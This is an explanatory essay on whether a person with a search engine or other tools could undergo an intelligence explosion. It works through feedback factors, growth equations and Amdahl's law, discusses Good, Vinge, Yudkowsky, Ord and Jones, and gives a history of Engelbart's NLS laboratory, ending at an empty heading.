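# Whether a person with a search engine or other tools can undergo an intelligence explosion

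## The question and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing growth in a system's intelligence that comes from improvements the system makes to itself or its successors. The statistician I. J. Good described the process around 1960 with machines in mind, and most of the later literature concerns artificial intelligence. But people also use their intelligence, with the help of tools, to become more intelligent. Someone who looks up how to study, studies better as a result and then looks up something harder is in a loop similar to the one Good described. Whether a person with a search engine or a stronger aid could undergo an intelligence explosion depends partly on facts about brains, tools and rates of return, and partly on what "self-improvement" means and what counts as the "self".

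### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then takes a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
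4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good (1959) had already sketched the same idea in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He imagined putting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and expected an explosion from that point on. He did not spell out in either version that this step repeats. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the 1965 argument needs one machine to create a second and the second to create a third, with each better at design than the one before.

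Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but this does not follow from the first three steps, because the next improvement might be so much harder for a better machine to make that progress stalls. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates the argument as a series of generations of machines, each creating a more intelligent one. The missing premise is that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design, which he calls the proportionality thesis. Much of the later dispute is about whether this thesis holds, and for which systems.

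Good wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats might come from people and machines working very closely together. A mathematician could use a computer as rough paper, an idea Good got from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman in 1946. A chess player could supply the imagination and leave routine calculation to the machine. But Good gave this partnership a supporting role. He expected that by about 1980 its feats would encourage large grants for further development. Once the first ultraintelligent machine existed, such machines would design all the later ones, so in his account people are no longer part of the process by the time the explosion gets going.

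### People in the loop

The steps also apply to any designer that can build a better designer than itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that because intelligence produces technology, technology that can create minds smarter than the smartest existing humans would create a feedback loop. His example was people with brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a computer. They would probably use their improved intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

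The essay distinguishes this core claim from a stronger one, that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that progress speeds up from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors. The interface example supports only the core claim, because the pace of progress still depends in large part on the speed of neurons as long as brains do much of the designing.

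Yudkowsky has not become more hopeful about interfaces since. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, answers no. Yudkowsky and Soares favor augmenting human intelligence but consider it far more constrained than AI as a way to produce ever-greater intelligence. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. But their answer is about keeping pace with AI, and augmented people could fall behind AI and still be in a loop that accelerates.

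In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave people a larger part. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, three of which involve people: large computer networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The fourth is a computer that is "awake". He called the route through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely easier than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and that building on a working mind ought to be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then making one from nothing.

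Vinge's examples resemble the search engine case. He wrote that every improvement in people's ability to access and share information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation, even without a network connection, could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. He thought the worldwide Internet, treated as a combined human and machine tool, was moving fastest of all the projects he proposed and might reach the goal first.

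Those examples are better evidence that a person with tools can reach a high level of ability than that this ability feeds back into better tools. The PhD who gets full marks this year will get full marks next year, but the score does not improve the workstation. Vinge's closest example of feedback is Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without the help that system administrators gave one another there. Usenet therefore helped to keep its own machinery running, but that falls short of making it grow.

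He also uses "intelligence" broadly. Without the workstation, the PhD scores the same as before, so something has become more intelligent only if we count the person and the workstation as one system, rather than counting only what the brain can do. A system's boundary determines which people and tools belong to it, and many disagreements about amplified humans are about where to draw that boundary.

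Intelligence amplification is the use of tools, such as a pocket calculator, to increase what a person can do intellectually, whether or not the gain feeds back into better tools or a better user. Three decades before Vinge wrote, the engineer Douglas Engelbart had built a research program on amplification in which the gain does feed back.

### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a series of many improvements to a system, each of which also makes the system better at making the next one. Writers differ over how much of the work the system must do itself and how successful the process must be to count.

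In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) says that a recursively self-improving system must get "better at getting better", and that its improvements should grow more substantial over time. Engineering a faster type of memory would count, but buying more memory would not, because the buyer is no better at improving itself afterwards. In the direct form of self-improvement, the system makes all the changes to itself. Yampolskiy classes teams of human scientists and AI programs as "indirect" improvement. He observed that computer scientists were already using steadily better software tools to produce better AI, but he would not call this self-improvement because the scientists themselves remained unenhanced.

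Ord's August 2026 definition is much wider. It covers loops in which people still do almost all of the work and loops in which AI does all of it. The AI may rewrite its own files or build a new system. The result may be an explosion, progress that is only some multiple faster, or gains that quickly taper off.

A compiler, which translates source code into something a computer can run, shows how much the two senses differ. Yampolskiy describes an optimizing compiler applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. He treats this as a good example of a process that converges instead of taking off. Under Ord's wording, the same process with an AI in place of the compiler is recursive self-improvement that fizzled.

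So two people could agree on every fact about a person with a search engine and still give opposite answers. In the narrow sense the case looks weak, because the company, rather than the user, improves the search engine, and the user's brain stays as it was. The user does learn things, but so did Yampolskiy's computer scientists, and he still called them unenhanced. In the wide sense the loop qualifies easily, but so does a loop that dies out after two rounds. The answer then depends on whether the growth is fast and sustained enough to be an explosion. Even the wide sense needs some stretching to cover this case, because Ord is writing about AI research, where each round produces a more capable AI, while in the simplest version of the search-engine case only the person improves.

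### A person and a search engine

Suppose someone wants to become better at intellectual work in general. She searches for advice on how to learn and finds that testing herself on material works better than rereading it. She also learns a few tricks for phrasing queries and judging sources. She practices until these are habits. Then, now able to find and absorb good material more quickly, she goes back to the search engine and looks for the next way to improve at both.

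The example is a candidate for an explosion only because of what she carries from one round into the next. Most learning does not work this way. If she uses the search engine to learn the kings of France, she knows more, but her next project, organic chemistry, takes as long as it would have anyway. A one-off productivity gain, such as a keyboard shortcut that saves ten minutes a day, raises her output once, unless she spends the saved time finding further improvements. If she uses the search engine to settle a question she could not have settled alone, she has amplified her intelligence without necessarily changing her next search.

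How much she carries over from one round to the next can be measured by a feedback factor, k, which is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement causes in the next round. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that result, through new fissions, from each neutron in a pile of uranium. Suppose the first round makes her 10 percent better at learning, with all gains measured against her starting ability. If k is 0.5, the next rounds add 5 percentage points, then 2.5, and the total never passes 20. If k is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points. If k is 1.2, the first ten rounds add about 260 points, and the rounds keep getting bigger. These figures are invented, but her gains would level off with any constant k below 1 and accelerate with any constant k above 1.

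### Four conditions for an explosion

The argument that such a loop could explode comes down to four conditions.

Part of each gain has to be reinvestable, meaning that it makes the next improvement to the system easier or faster. Good's machines meet this condition by definition, because they get better at designing machines. Most searches with a search engine answer the question at hand but don't make the searcher better at searching or learning.

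Returns must not shrink too fast either. Yudkowsky gives a pessimistic case in which an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units return about 6.9, and reinvesting those as well raises the return by less than 0.01. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar point against Good's "unquestionably": if the growth rate of machine intelligence rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, growth is barely faster than a straight line. The author finds it very plausible that designing machines has such diminishing returns, as chess does, but says nobody can know for sure. A searcher also faces diminishing returns, because the most useful advice on how to learn is the easiest to find, so the early rounds use it up.

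A feedback factor just above 1 is not obviously an explosion. Yudkowsky assigns that value to the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvest what they discover, and he distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic or technological speedup. Others draw the line elsewhere, and one essay states the opposite view in its title, *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*.

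The system must also be able to change the parts that limit it. Much of Yudkowsky's argument that machines could undergo an intelligence explosion depends on this condition. People's gains from agriculture, science and computers have compounded, but people have never been able to use those gains to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or improve the low-level algorithms of their neural circuits. An AI could use its gains to make such changes to itself, so he expects its growth curve to rise sharply above the human one. The searcher can change her habits and her notes, but she cannot rewrite her brain or the search engine's code.

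Finally, the loop needs enough running time, which depends on how long each round takes and how much of the day the loop runs. The nuclear pile illustrates this, though Yudkowsky warns against reading it as an argument by analogy. The first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that fission products release after a delay. With the same k from the immediate neutrons alone, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yampolskiy counts the absence of breaks and sleep among the advantages that AI systems would have over human programmers. Good put the most a person can learn in a lifetime at ten million statements, or about 400 a day over seventy years. The searcher sleeps, tires, has other things to do and eventually dies, so her loop gets few rounds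 and each is slow.

A shortage of running time limits improvement in a different way from shrinking returns. With k at 0.5, the searcher in the example gains just under 20 percent in total, whether she goes through ten rounds or ten thousand. With k above 1, she keeps accelerating, and how far she gets depends on how long she has. If the first round brings 1 percent, each round takes a year and k is 1.02, she gains about 60 percent in forty years, which would be good progress for a career but not an explosion.

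## How a fixed human step limits growth

With a better search engine, the searcher spends less time looking for advice on how to learn, but she still has to read the advice, try it out and practice until it becomes a habit. Such work is a human step, meaning a part of the improvement loop that only a person can do, at a speed the tools do not change. Any combination of a person and tools has at least one human step if the person contributes something the tools cannot. In simple models, the kinds of growth that remain possible depend largely on whether this step limits how much improvement a round can bring or only how long a round takes.

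### A compiler that speeds itself up

Self-improvement loops can stop producing gains even when no person is involved. Yampolskiy's self-optimizing compiler stopped improving after a few passes, and in 2008 Yudkowsky worked through an idealized version with exact numbers.

An optimizing compiler should make a program faster and change nothing else about it. If a compiler recompiles itself, the faster copy normally applies the same optimizations to the same code, so a second pass produces the same program as the first. A second pass helps only if the compiler ran out of time before trying every optimization, because the faster copy can try more of them in the same time.

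Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20 percent faster. Suppose also that the gain is proportional to how much searching the compiler does, an assumption Yudkowsky called unrealistic. On the second pass the compiler does 1.2 times as much searching, so the new copy is 1.2 × 20 = 24 percent faster than the original. The third pass gives 1.24 × 20 = 24.8 percent and the fourth 24.96 percent. The total gain approaches 25 percent but never exceeds it.

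Measured against the original compiler, the successive gains are 20 points, 4, 0.8 and 0.16. Each is a fifth of the one before, so the feedback factor k is 0.2, and the total is a geometric series:

20 + 20k + 20k² + 20k³ + … = 20 / (1 − k) = 20 / 0.8 = 25

If each gain is k times the one before, and k is a constant below 1, a first gain of g leads to a total gain of g / (1 − k). A loop can therefore produce a large total gain without exploding. A first gain of 20 percent would grow to a total of 200 percent with k at 0.9, and to 2,000 percent with k at 0.99.

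### From rounds to rates of growth

A feedback factor compares one round with the next. To describe growth over time, economists and modelers of AI progress often use a rate equation instead:

dA/dt = c·A^r

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how much an increase in capability speeds up further increases. Doubling A multiplies dA/dt by 2^r.

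When r is 0, capability has no effect on the rate, and A grows linearly. When r is 0.5, doubling A makes it rise about 41 percent faster. But each doubling requires twice as large an increase as the one before, so it takes about 41 percent longer, and A grows roughly as the square of time. Any r between 0 and 1 gives this kind of growth, which is faster than linear and slower than exponential.

At r = 1 the rate keeps up exactly with A. Every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth.

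When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If r is 2, that fraction is one half, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. On a graph, A has a vertical asymptote at the two-year mark. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects a real system to reach infinity. The usual view is that something outside the model takes over first, and that the equation may still fit well over a huge range of capability before then.

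The two descriptions do not match perfectly. If growth follows the square of time, the gains in successive equal periods are 1, 3, 5 and 7, so k stays above 1 but keeps falling toward it. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never levels off as the compiler does. Ord points out that this results from using a simple power of A, and that more flexible equations can easily produce a ceiling. A model with r below 1 may therefore overestimate the growth of a loop that is running out of improvements.

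### Research with a fixed number of people

The rate equation leaves out who does the work. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technological progress that puts the researchers in:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The other symbols, as Ord explains them, are:

- δ, the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, at most 1, for the "stepping-on-toes" effect. Twice as many researchers working at once get less than twice as much done, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
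- β, above 0, for the "fishing-out" effect. People find the easy ideas first, so later ones are harder to find.

This example uses illustrative values, β = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. How quickly ideas get harder to find is an empirical question.

If the number of researchers is fixed, L^λ is a constant and the equation reduces to the earlier one with r = 0.5, so technology grows as the square of time. The researchers do benefit from what they invent, since A is still on the right-hand side, but not enough to keep up with the growing difficulty. If the first doubling takes ten years, the fifth takes forty. Hiring ten times as many researchers would give a one-time speedup of about 5.6 times, but r would still be 0.5.

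Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth, which was itself partly due to technology. In his equation, if the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year, technology eventually grows by λ/β percent a year, which is 1.5 percent with these numbers.

Now let the research labor itself scale with A. Suppose AI systems do all the research and A is their efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power yields. The labor supply is then L = C·A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

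dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and with the same illustrative numbers the exponent is 1 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 1.25. Each doubling now takes about 16 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the whole series fits into about 6.3 years, even with no growth in computing power. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before, and the stepping-on-toes effect is just as strong. The only difference is that each improvement now adds researchers.

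Automating research does not by itself make growth faster than exponential, because the exponent exceeds 1 only when λ is larger than β. If λ were 0.4, fully automated research would give an exponent of 0.9, and growth would stay below exponential. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Ord says a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because its researchers multiply without getting smarter. He therefore treats it as something like a lower bound.

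The value of λ is open to dispute. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights must come one after another, so running more copies of an AI does not produce them sooner. In Jones's equation, that would put λ near 0 for the inventive part of research, and with β at 0.5 the exponent would fall back to 0.5 even with no people involved. The argument rests on a model of how work divides up, not on measurements of research. Yudkowsky notes that the chipmaker Intel has not doubled its research staff to bring out new chips twice as fast, and infers that Intel expects its largest returns from discoveries that depend on earlier ones.

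But *The Novelty Bottleneck* does not rule out fast progress. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a human researcher could get through a year of successive insights in less than four days. A person with better tools can't speed up this way, because the tools do not make her neurons fire faster, so any insights she must have herself still come at human speed.

The first version of Jones's equation therefore applies to the searcher. A better search engine raises A, but L stays at one person. The second version would apply only if her tools added research labor, which means doing work that would otherwise take another researcher.

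### When tools speed up only part of the work

Jones's equation treats labor as a single quantity, whereas most real work with tools is a mixture. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl first applied to computers with many processors, covers the mixed case. If tools make a share p of the work s times as fast and leave the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

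If a project has 90 hours of work that tools can speed up and 10 hours that they can't, tools that are ten times as fast cut the 90 hours to 9, so the project takes 19 hours instead of 100. With infinitely fast tools, the project would still take 10 hours. As s grows without limit, the formula approaches 1 / (1 − p).

| Share of the work that tools speed up | Speed-up with tools 10 times as fast | Speed-up with infinitely fast tools |
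|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

The 1.25 in the first row equals the compiler's ceiling because both come from 1 / (1 − 0.2). The 0.2 was a feedback factor for the compiler, but here it is a share of the work.

The law also shows why a loop with a human step tends to gain less from each round of improvement. Suppose tools do half the work of building better tools. Doubling their speed makes the whole job 33 percent faster. A second doubling adds 20 percent, a third 11 percent and a fourth 6 percent. Each doubling leaves a smaller gain to reinvest in the next round because the human half takes up more of the remaining time.

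Even these ceilings can be too high, because the part that isn't sped up can get harder as output grows. Yudkowsky gives an example in which every meal takes one hot dog and one bun. Each bun costs one unit of effort. The first hot dog also costs one unit, but each later one costs one unit more than the last. Nine meals therefore cost 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns, or 54 in all. If buns become free, 54 units still won't make a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs cost 55. Buns were a sixth of the work, so Amdahl's law would have allowed up to 20 percent more meals.

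Other assumptions raise the ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that L people can achieve when AI does a share α of the tasks with unlimited computing power:

L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The symbol σ measures how well extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If σ is 0, extra work can't make up for any of the shortage, and the formula becomes L / (1 − α), which is Amdahl's ceiling. The people in this model move to whichever tasks are left, so with 90 percent of the work automated they get ten times as much done. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling at 90 percent automation is 100 instead of 10. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit.

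When σ is 1, a fixed human contribution need not prevent an explosion. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) presents a growth model in which technology and output grow to infinity in finite time once automation passes a threshold. People still contribute to producing both goods and ideas in this model, but their contribution is multiplied by that of machines. Doubling the machines therefore raises research output by the same percentage however few people there are per machine. The threshold depends on how far automation has gone in producing ideas and in producing goods, and on the returns to accumulated knowledge.

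How much a fixed human step limits growth depends on whether extra machine work can substitute for the missing human work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor as a bottleneck whose severity depends on how complementary it is to the other inputs, and applies the same reasoning to data and to computing power for experiments. Substitution seems easy for some tasks. For example, a mathematician who can't spare an afternoon to judge which of two approaches is better can have the tools try both. Substitution is nearly impossible when the searcher has to learn a skill herself, because search results can't replace practice.

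The ceiling also rises if the human share of the work shrinks. With σ at 0, automating 95 percent of the work instead of 90 raises the ceiling from 10 to 20, and automating 99 percent raises it to 100. Making the tools faster without widening what they can do eventually achieves very little. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the human-only share then shrinks too slowly to sustain acceleration. But if a person and their tools undergo an intelligence explosion by shrinking the human share, the combination is becoming an AI system without a person in it.

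### Engineers who run on their own chips

Computers help engineers design better computers, and a thought experiment by Yudkowsky suggests that this loop hasn't led to an explosion because the engineers themselves don't get faster. For decades, computing speeds doubled about every 18 months, a form of Moore's law, while the engineers kept thinking at the same speed. If the engineers were instead programs running on the chips they designed, the first doubling would still take 18 months. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months. Yudkowsky calculates that the doublings would reach infinity after 36 months.

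In the rate equation, human engineers give r = 1 because every doubling takes the same time. Running the engineers on the chips multiplies their pace by the chips' speed, which raises r to 2.

Yudkowsky did not mean this scenario as a forecast. It assumes that robots, sensors and factories speed up along with the engineers, and it considers faster minds rather than smarter ones. He expects an AI to gain more from better algorithms, and to spread onto existing hardware rather than wait for new chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the physical objection that nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips arbitrarily, and that this limit would dampen the feedback.

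He also proposed a test for telling the two situations apart. Intel's engineers of 2008 would be given either only computers from 1998 or computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers couldn't learn anything from the technology inside. If the loop from computers back to chip design were strong, progress would slow drastically in the first case and speed up drastically in the second. Yudkowsky guessed that the effect would be small, and that a doubling might take 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18. He added that he did not work at Intel and would accept correction. The engineers who run on their own chips, by contrast, would work 64 times as fast if they were given chips six doublings ahead.

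Feedback depends on how much a better tool speeds up the work, so even an indispensable tool can fail this test. By 2013 the largest chips in one of Intel's product lines had over two billion transistors, and no one could have designed them without computers. But computers could be necessary for that work without better ones speeding it up much.

While debating Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson objected to his use of the word "recursion". If it means accelerating growth, Hanson said, it's an open question whether any given scenario is recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next one grow, it's an open question whether the loop accelerates, since some don't. He also thought the chip model was extremely stark because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

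Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither. By his definition, adding a recursion means taking a process whose output depends on time, y = F(t), and making its growth rate depend on its output so far, dy/dt = F(y). Such a process can still stall if F is flat or bounded. Hanson answered that recursion in this sense is either present or absent, so Yudkowsky's description of Engelbart's computer tools as "not recursive enough" made no sense. When Yudkowsky returned to the test of whether better computers would change Intel's pace tremendously or only fractionally, Hanson asked where the line between the two was, and doubted that anyone could draw it outside a very simple model.

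Hanson was right that the test measures a matter of degree, but the returns exponent, r, can quantify it. Ten years of Moore's law is about a hundredfold increase in computing speed. If that speedup shortens a doubling from 18 months to 17, the engineers' pace is proportional to computing speed to the power 0.012, compared with a power of 1 for imaginary engineers who run on their own chips. So if research otherwise kept a steady pace, r would be 1.012 for Intel and 2 for the imaginary engineers. Because both values are above 1, both growth equations have a vertical asymptote, but Intel's is about 175 years away, compared with three years for the imaginary engineers.

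These figures rest on Yudkowsky's guess about a single company, and Hanson's complaint about missing factors applies fully to them. If chips became even slightly harder to improve with each doubling, the added difficulty would cancel a feedback of 0.012 and push r below 1. Difficulty would have to rise far more steeply to push r below 1 for engineers who speed up with their own chips.

### How long a round takes

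If people still do half the work in the chip loop, 9 of the first 18 months are a fixed human step, and the other 9 are work by programs that double in speed with each generation of chips. The rounds take 18 months, then 13.5, then 11.25, and approach 9 months. After ten years the chips have doubled eleven times, compared with six at the old pace. This is a large gain, but growth no longer has an asymptote at 36 months.

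Ord proves that this holds in general. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. A vertical asymptote requires that the generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total, and that the gains from those rounds add up to infinity. The first condition is necessary because finitely many finite gains have a finite sum, so reaching infinity by a given date means completing infinitely many rounds before it.

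If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so an asymptote is impossible however large the gains are. Rounds that keep getting shorter may not produce one either. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit. But if the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and adding the same amount of capability in every round is enough to produce an asymptote.

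A human step of fixed length sets a minimum generation time. If the step takes a month, the loop runs at most twelve times a year. The rate equation leaves out this limit because it treats feedback as instantaneous, so it gives an asymptote for every r above 1.

A fixed human step sets a minimum time for each round of improvement, but growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes exactly a year and squares the system's capability. Starting from 2, capability is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. This eventually exceeds any exponential, even though every round still takes a year. Ord finds that when the time per round is fixed, growth is faster than exponential whenever the gain per round rises more than in proportion to capability. So a slow human step alone does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because growth can come from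 larger gains per round.

Ord considers a different course quite plausible for AI, in which each round of self-improvement raises capability by a constant proportion. Growth speeds up while the rounds are getting shorter. Once they reach their minimum length, growth settles into a new and faster exponential, and eventually capability levels off. In his examples, a round takes decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for a better way of training models, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. He thinks continued self-improvement might shorten any of these times substantially, but that each would probably reach some minimum. A round that includes a human step can't be shorter than that step.

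He also warns against being reassured by the lack of an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is also the maximum when tools do 90 percent of the work.

A human step limits growth more when it restricts how much a tool can improve, as well as how often. Suppose that someone has to approve each new version of a tool, and that this takes a week whether the version is slightly better or vastly better. The weekly gain can then keep growing, because the approval limits only how often a new version comes out. If she instead has to check every change, and each takes two hours, she can check twenty in a forty-hour week. If each change improves the tool by half a percent, the tool gets about 10 percent better a week and doubles every seven weeks. This growth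 is very fast, but only exponential. To grow faster, the tool would need bigger changes, but if a change that brings twice the percentage gain takes twice as long to check, the weekly gain stays at about 10 percent.

The searcher's practice is more like the checking than the approval, because each new habit takes its own weeks of repetition, no matter how quickly she found the advice.

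## Engelbart's plan to build tools that build better tools

A human step does not stay fixed if better tools change the person's skills or methods. Engelbart (1962) argued in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report written at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) for the US Air Force, that better tools would change both. People would develop new methods to suit their tools, and those methods would help them design better tools. He and a team then tried this for more than a decade, and Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued over why it had not led to an intelligence explosion.

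### The person and the tools as one system

Engelbart wanted to improve what he called the H-LAM/T system, a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. Artifacts include pencils and computers. Language includes both the concepts a person thinks in and the words for them. Methodology covers ways of organizing work, such as making an outline before a draft. A change to any of these could make changes to the others worthwhile, so he wanted to redesign them together.

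People joked that Engelbart was looking for an "intelligence amplifier", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. He first rejected the term because he didn't expect to make anyone more intelligent, but he accepted it after considering where a computer system's intelligence lies. A programmer and then an engineer could take the system apart level by level, down to the transistors, without finding a part that contains the intelligence, because it comes from how the parts are organized. He reasoned that tools and methods add further levels of organization on top of the brain's own. The amplified intelligence therefore belongs to the person and the tools together, while the person's native intelligence stays the same.

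To see how tools might affect thinking, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. His writing became slower and less precise, he had to write larger when he hurried, and writing a passage twice tired his hand and arm. He then asked how civilization would have developed if people had never had a better writing tool. He suggested that record-keeping would have taken a very different form, and that the effort of writing would have discouraged calculation and carefully reasoned argument.

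The experiment shows that a bad tool can slow people down, but a better one wouldn't necessarily speed them up by as much. Suppose handwriting takes 10 hours of a 100-hour project. A brick that makes handwriting ten times slower raises the total to 190 hours, while a pencil that wrote instantly would lower it only to 90.

Engelbart expected better tools to change how people worked as well as save them time. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a hand-held stylus that could read typed text and copy it into a new draft. A writer could write down her thoughts in any order, rearrange them quickly and so keep track of more complicated lines of thought. She might then find it worth keeping special files to draw on, which would make still more complex methods practical.

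Engelbart called a gain "one-pass" if a better tool only speeds up the work. A regenerative gain also leads to further improvements. For example, handling symbols more easily helps a person form better concepts, which help her organize more powerful ways of handling symbols, including some that were beyond her before. Engelbart thought most people who considered using computers for intellectual work imagined only the one-pass gain. He expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others, but he did not estimate the feedback factor k, which measures how much each improvement adds to the next.

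### Augmenting the researchers first

Engelbart proposed augmenting computer programmers first. They already worked with computers, they could tackle realistic problems alone, and their success was easy to judge because a program either works or doesn't. Research on computer tools also takes a lot of programming, so the researchers would be developing tools, in his words, "for a class to which they themselves belong", and could use those tools to speed up their own work.

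Engelbart recommended giving a group of four to six people the job of becoming better at their job. They would write whatever programs their research required and put each improvement to use quickly, even if it was rough. He had earlier favored controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but changed his mind partly because he came to see how much feedback could contribute. He thought that if the group was making headway, the gains would be obvious without sophisticated measurement. If they weren't obvious after a year or so, the group should start using more scientific methods.

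Once the group had shown that the approach worked, some researchers would keep improving the group's own tools while others turned the results into systems for other professions. The first general system would include a kit for solving problems and another for making tools, so users could extend it to suit their work. Engelbart thought the original group's research could "probably spiral upwards indefinitely".

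The report includes a fictional demonstration by a character named Joe, in which three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart wrote the demonstration to give readers a feel for what might be possible, and nobody had measured the effect.

### What the laboratory built

In 1963 Engelbart got funding from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). He describes what followed in *Workstation History and the Augmented Knowledge Workshop* (Engelbart, 1986). His team in Menlo Park got little done in the first year because it had to use a computer in Santa Monica over a long-distance data link. Support from NASA then helped the team equip itself. In 1965 the team developed the mouse while comparing devices for selecting things on a screen.

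By 1966 Engelbart's programmers were writing, maintaining and documenting all their code in the On-Line System (NLS), the system they were building. Improving NLS therefore also improved the tool they used to build it, as he had planned.

On December 9, 1968, Engelbart demonstrated NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco. He sat on stage with a mouse and keyboard, connected to a computer 30 miles away in Menlo Park, and the audience watched on a 22-foot-high screen, according to DARPA's page *on line system*. For 90 minutes he and his colleagues edited text, retrieved documents and showed how they used NLS to plan their work and develop its code. Some of his colleagues appeared by video from the laboratory. Most of the audience had never seen a mouse. The event later became known as "The Mother of All Demos".

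The demonstration showed how advanced the tools were, but not whether they made the team faster at improving them. Some evidence that they did comes from 1970, when the team had to rewrite NLS for a different type of computer. The programmers wrote the new code in the existing NLS and sent it over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, to a computer of the new type at the University of Utah, where they could test and correct it from their own desks. Engelbart recalled that the job took a remarkably short time, and he gave part of the credit to NLS and part to the network. *Advanced Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (1970), a report on the laboratory's work, mentions "encouraging success" in moving the developers to on-line work. Neither account estimates how long the work would have taken without NLS, and even a large saving on this one job could be a one-pass gain.

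### How the project ended

By Engelbart's count, the laboratory grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 by 1976. From 1974 its sponsors increasingly paid for applications that other organizations wanted, and he writes that his own line of research "virtually stopped". In 1977 SRI transferred the system to the company Tymshare, which sold it as part of an office automation service.

*Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes trouble well before that. In 1970 and 1971, several of the people who had created NLS left for Xerox PARC, a new research center in Palo Alto that went on to play a leading role in personal computing. Engelbart had volunteered to run an information center for the ARPANET and hoped that its users would adopt NLS, but many of them wanted only a library, and simpler mail programs were available. In 1972 he put the whole staff into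 compulsory weekly discussion groups, where people complained about unclear goals and how little say they had.

His strategy of building for the builders may have added to these problems. Richard Watson, who led software development, wrote in 1973 that the information center had sometimes misjudged what network users needed because it saw their needs in terms of NLS. The center's staff also had to provide a stable service on a system that the researchers kept changing. Toolmakers who design for themselves can improve a tool for their own use without making it better for anyone else, and the laboratory needed other people to want its tools.

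### Hanson's imaginary tool company

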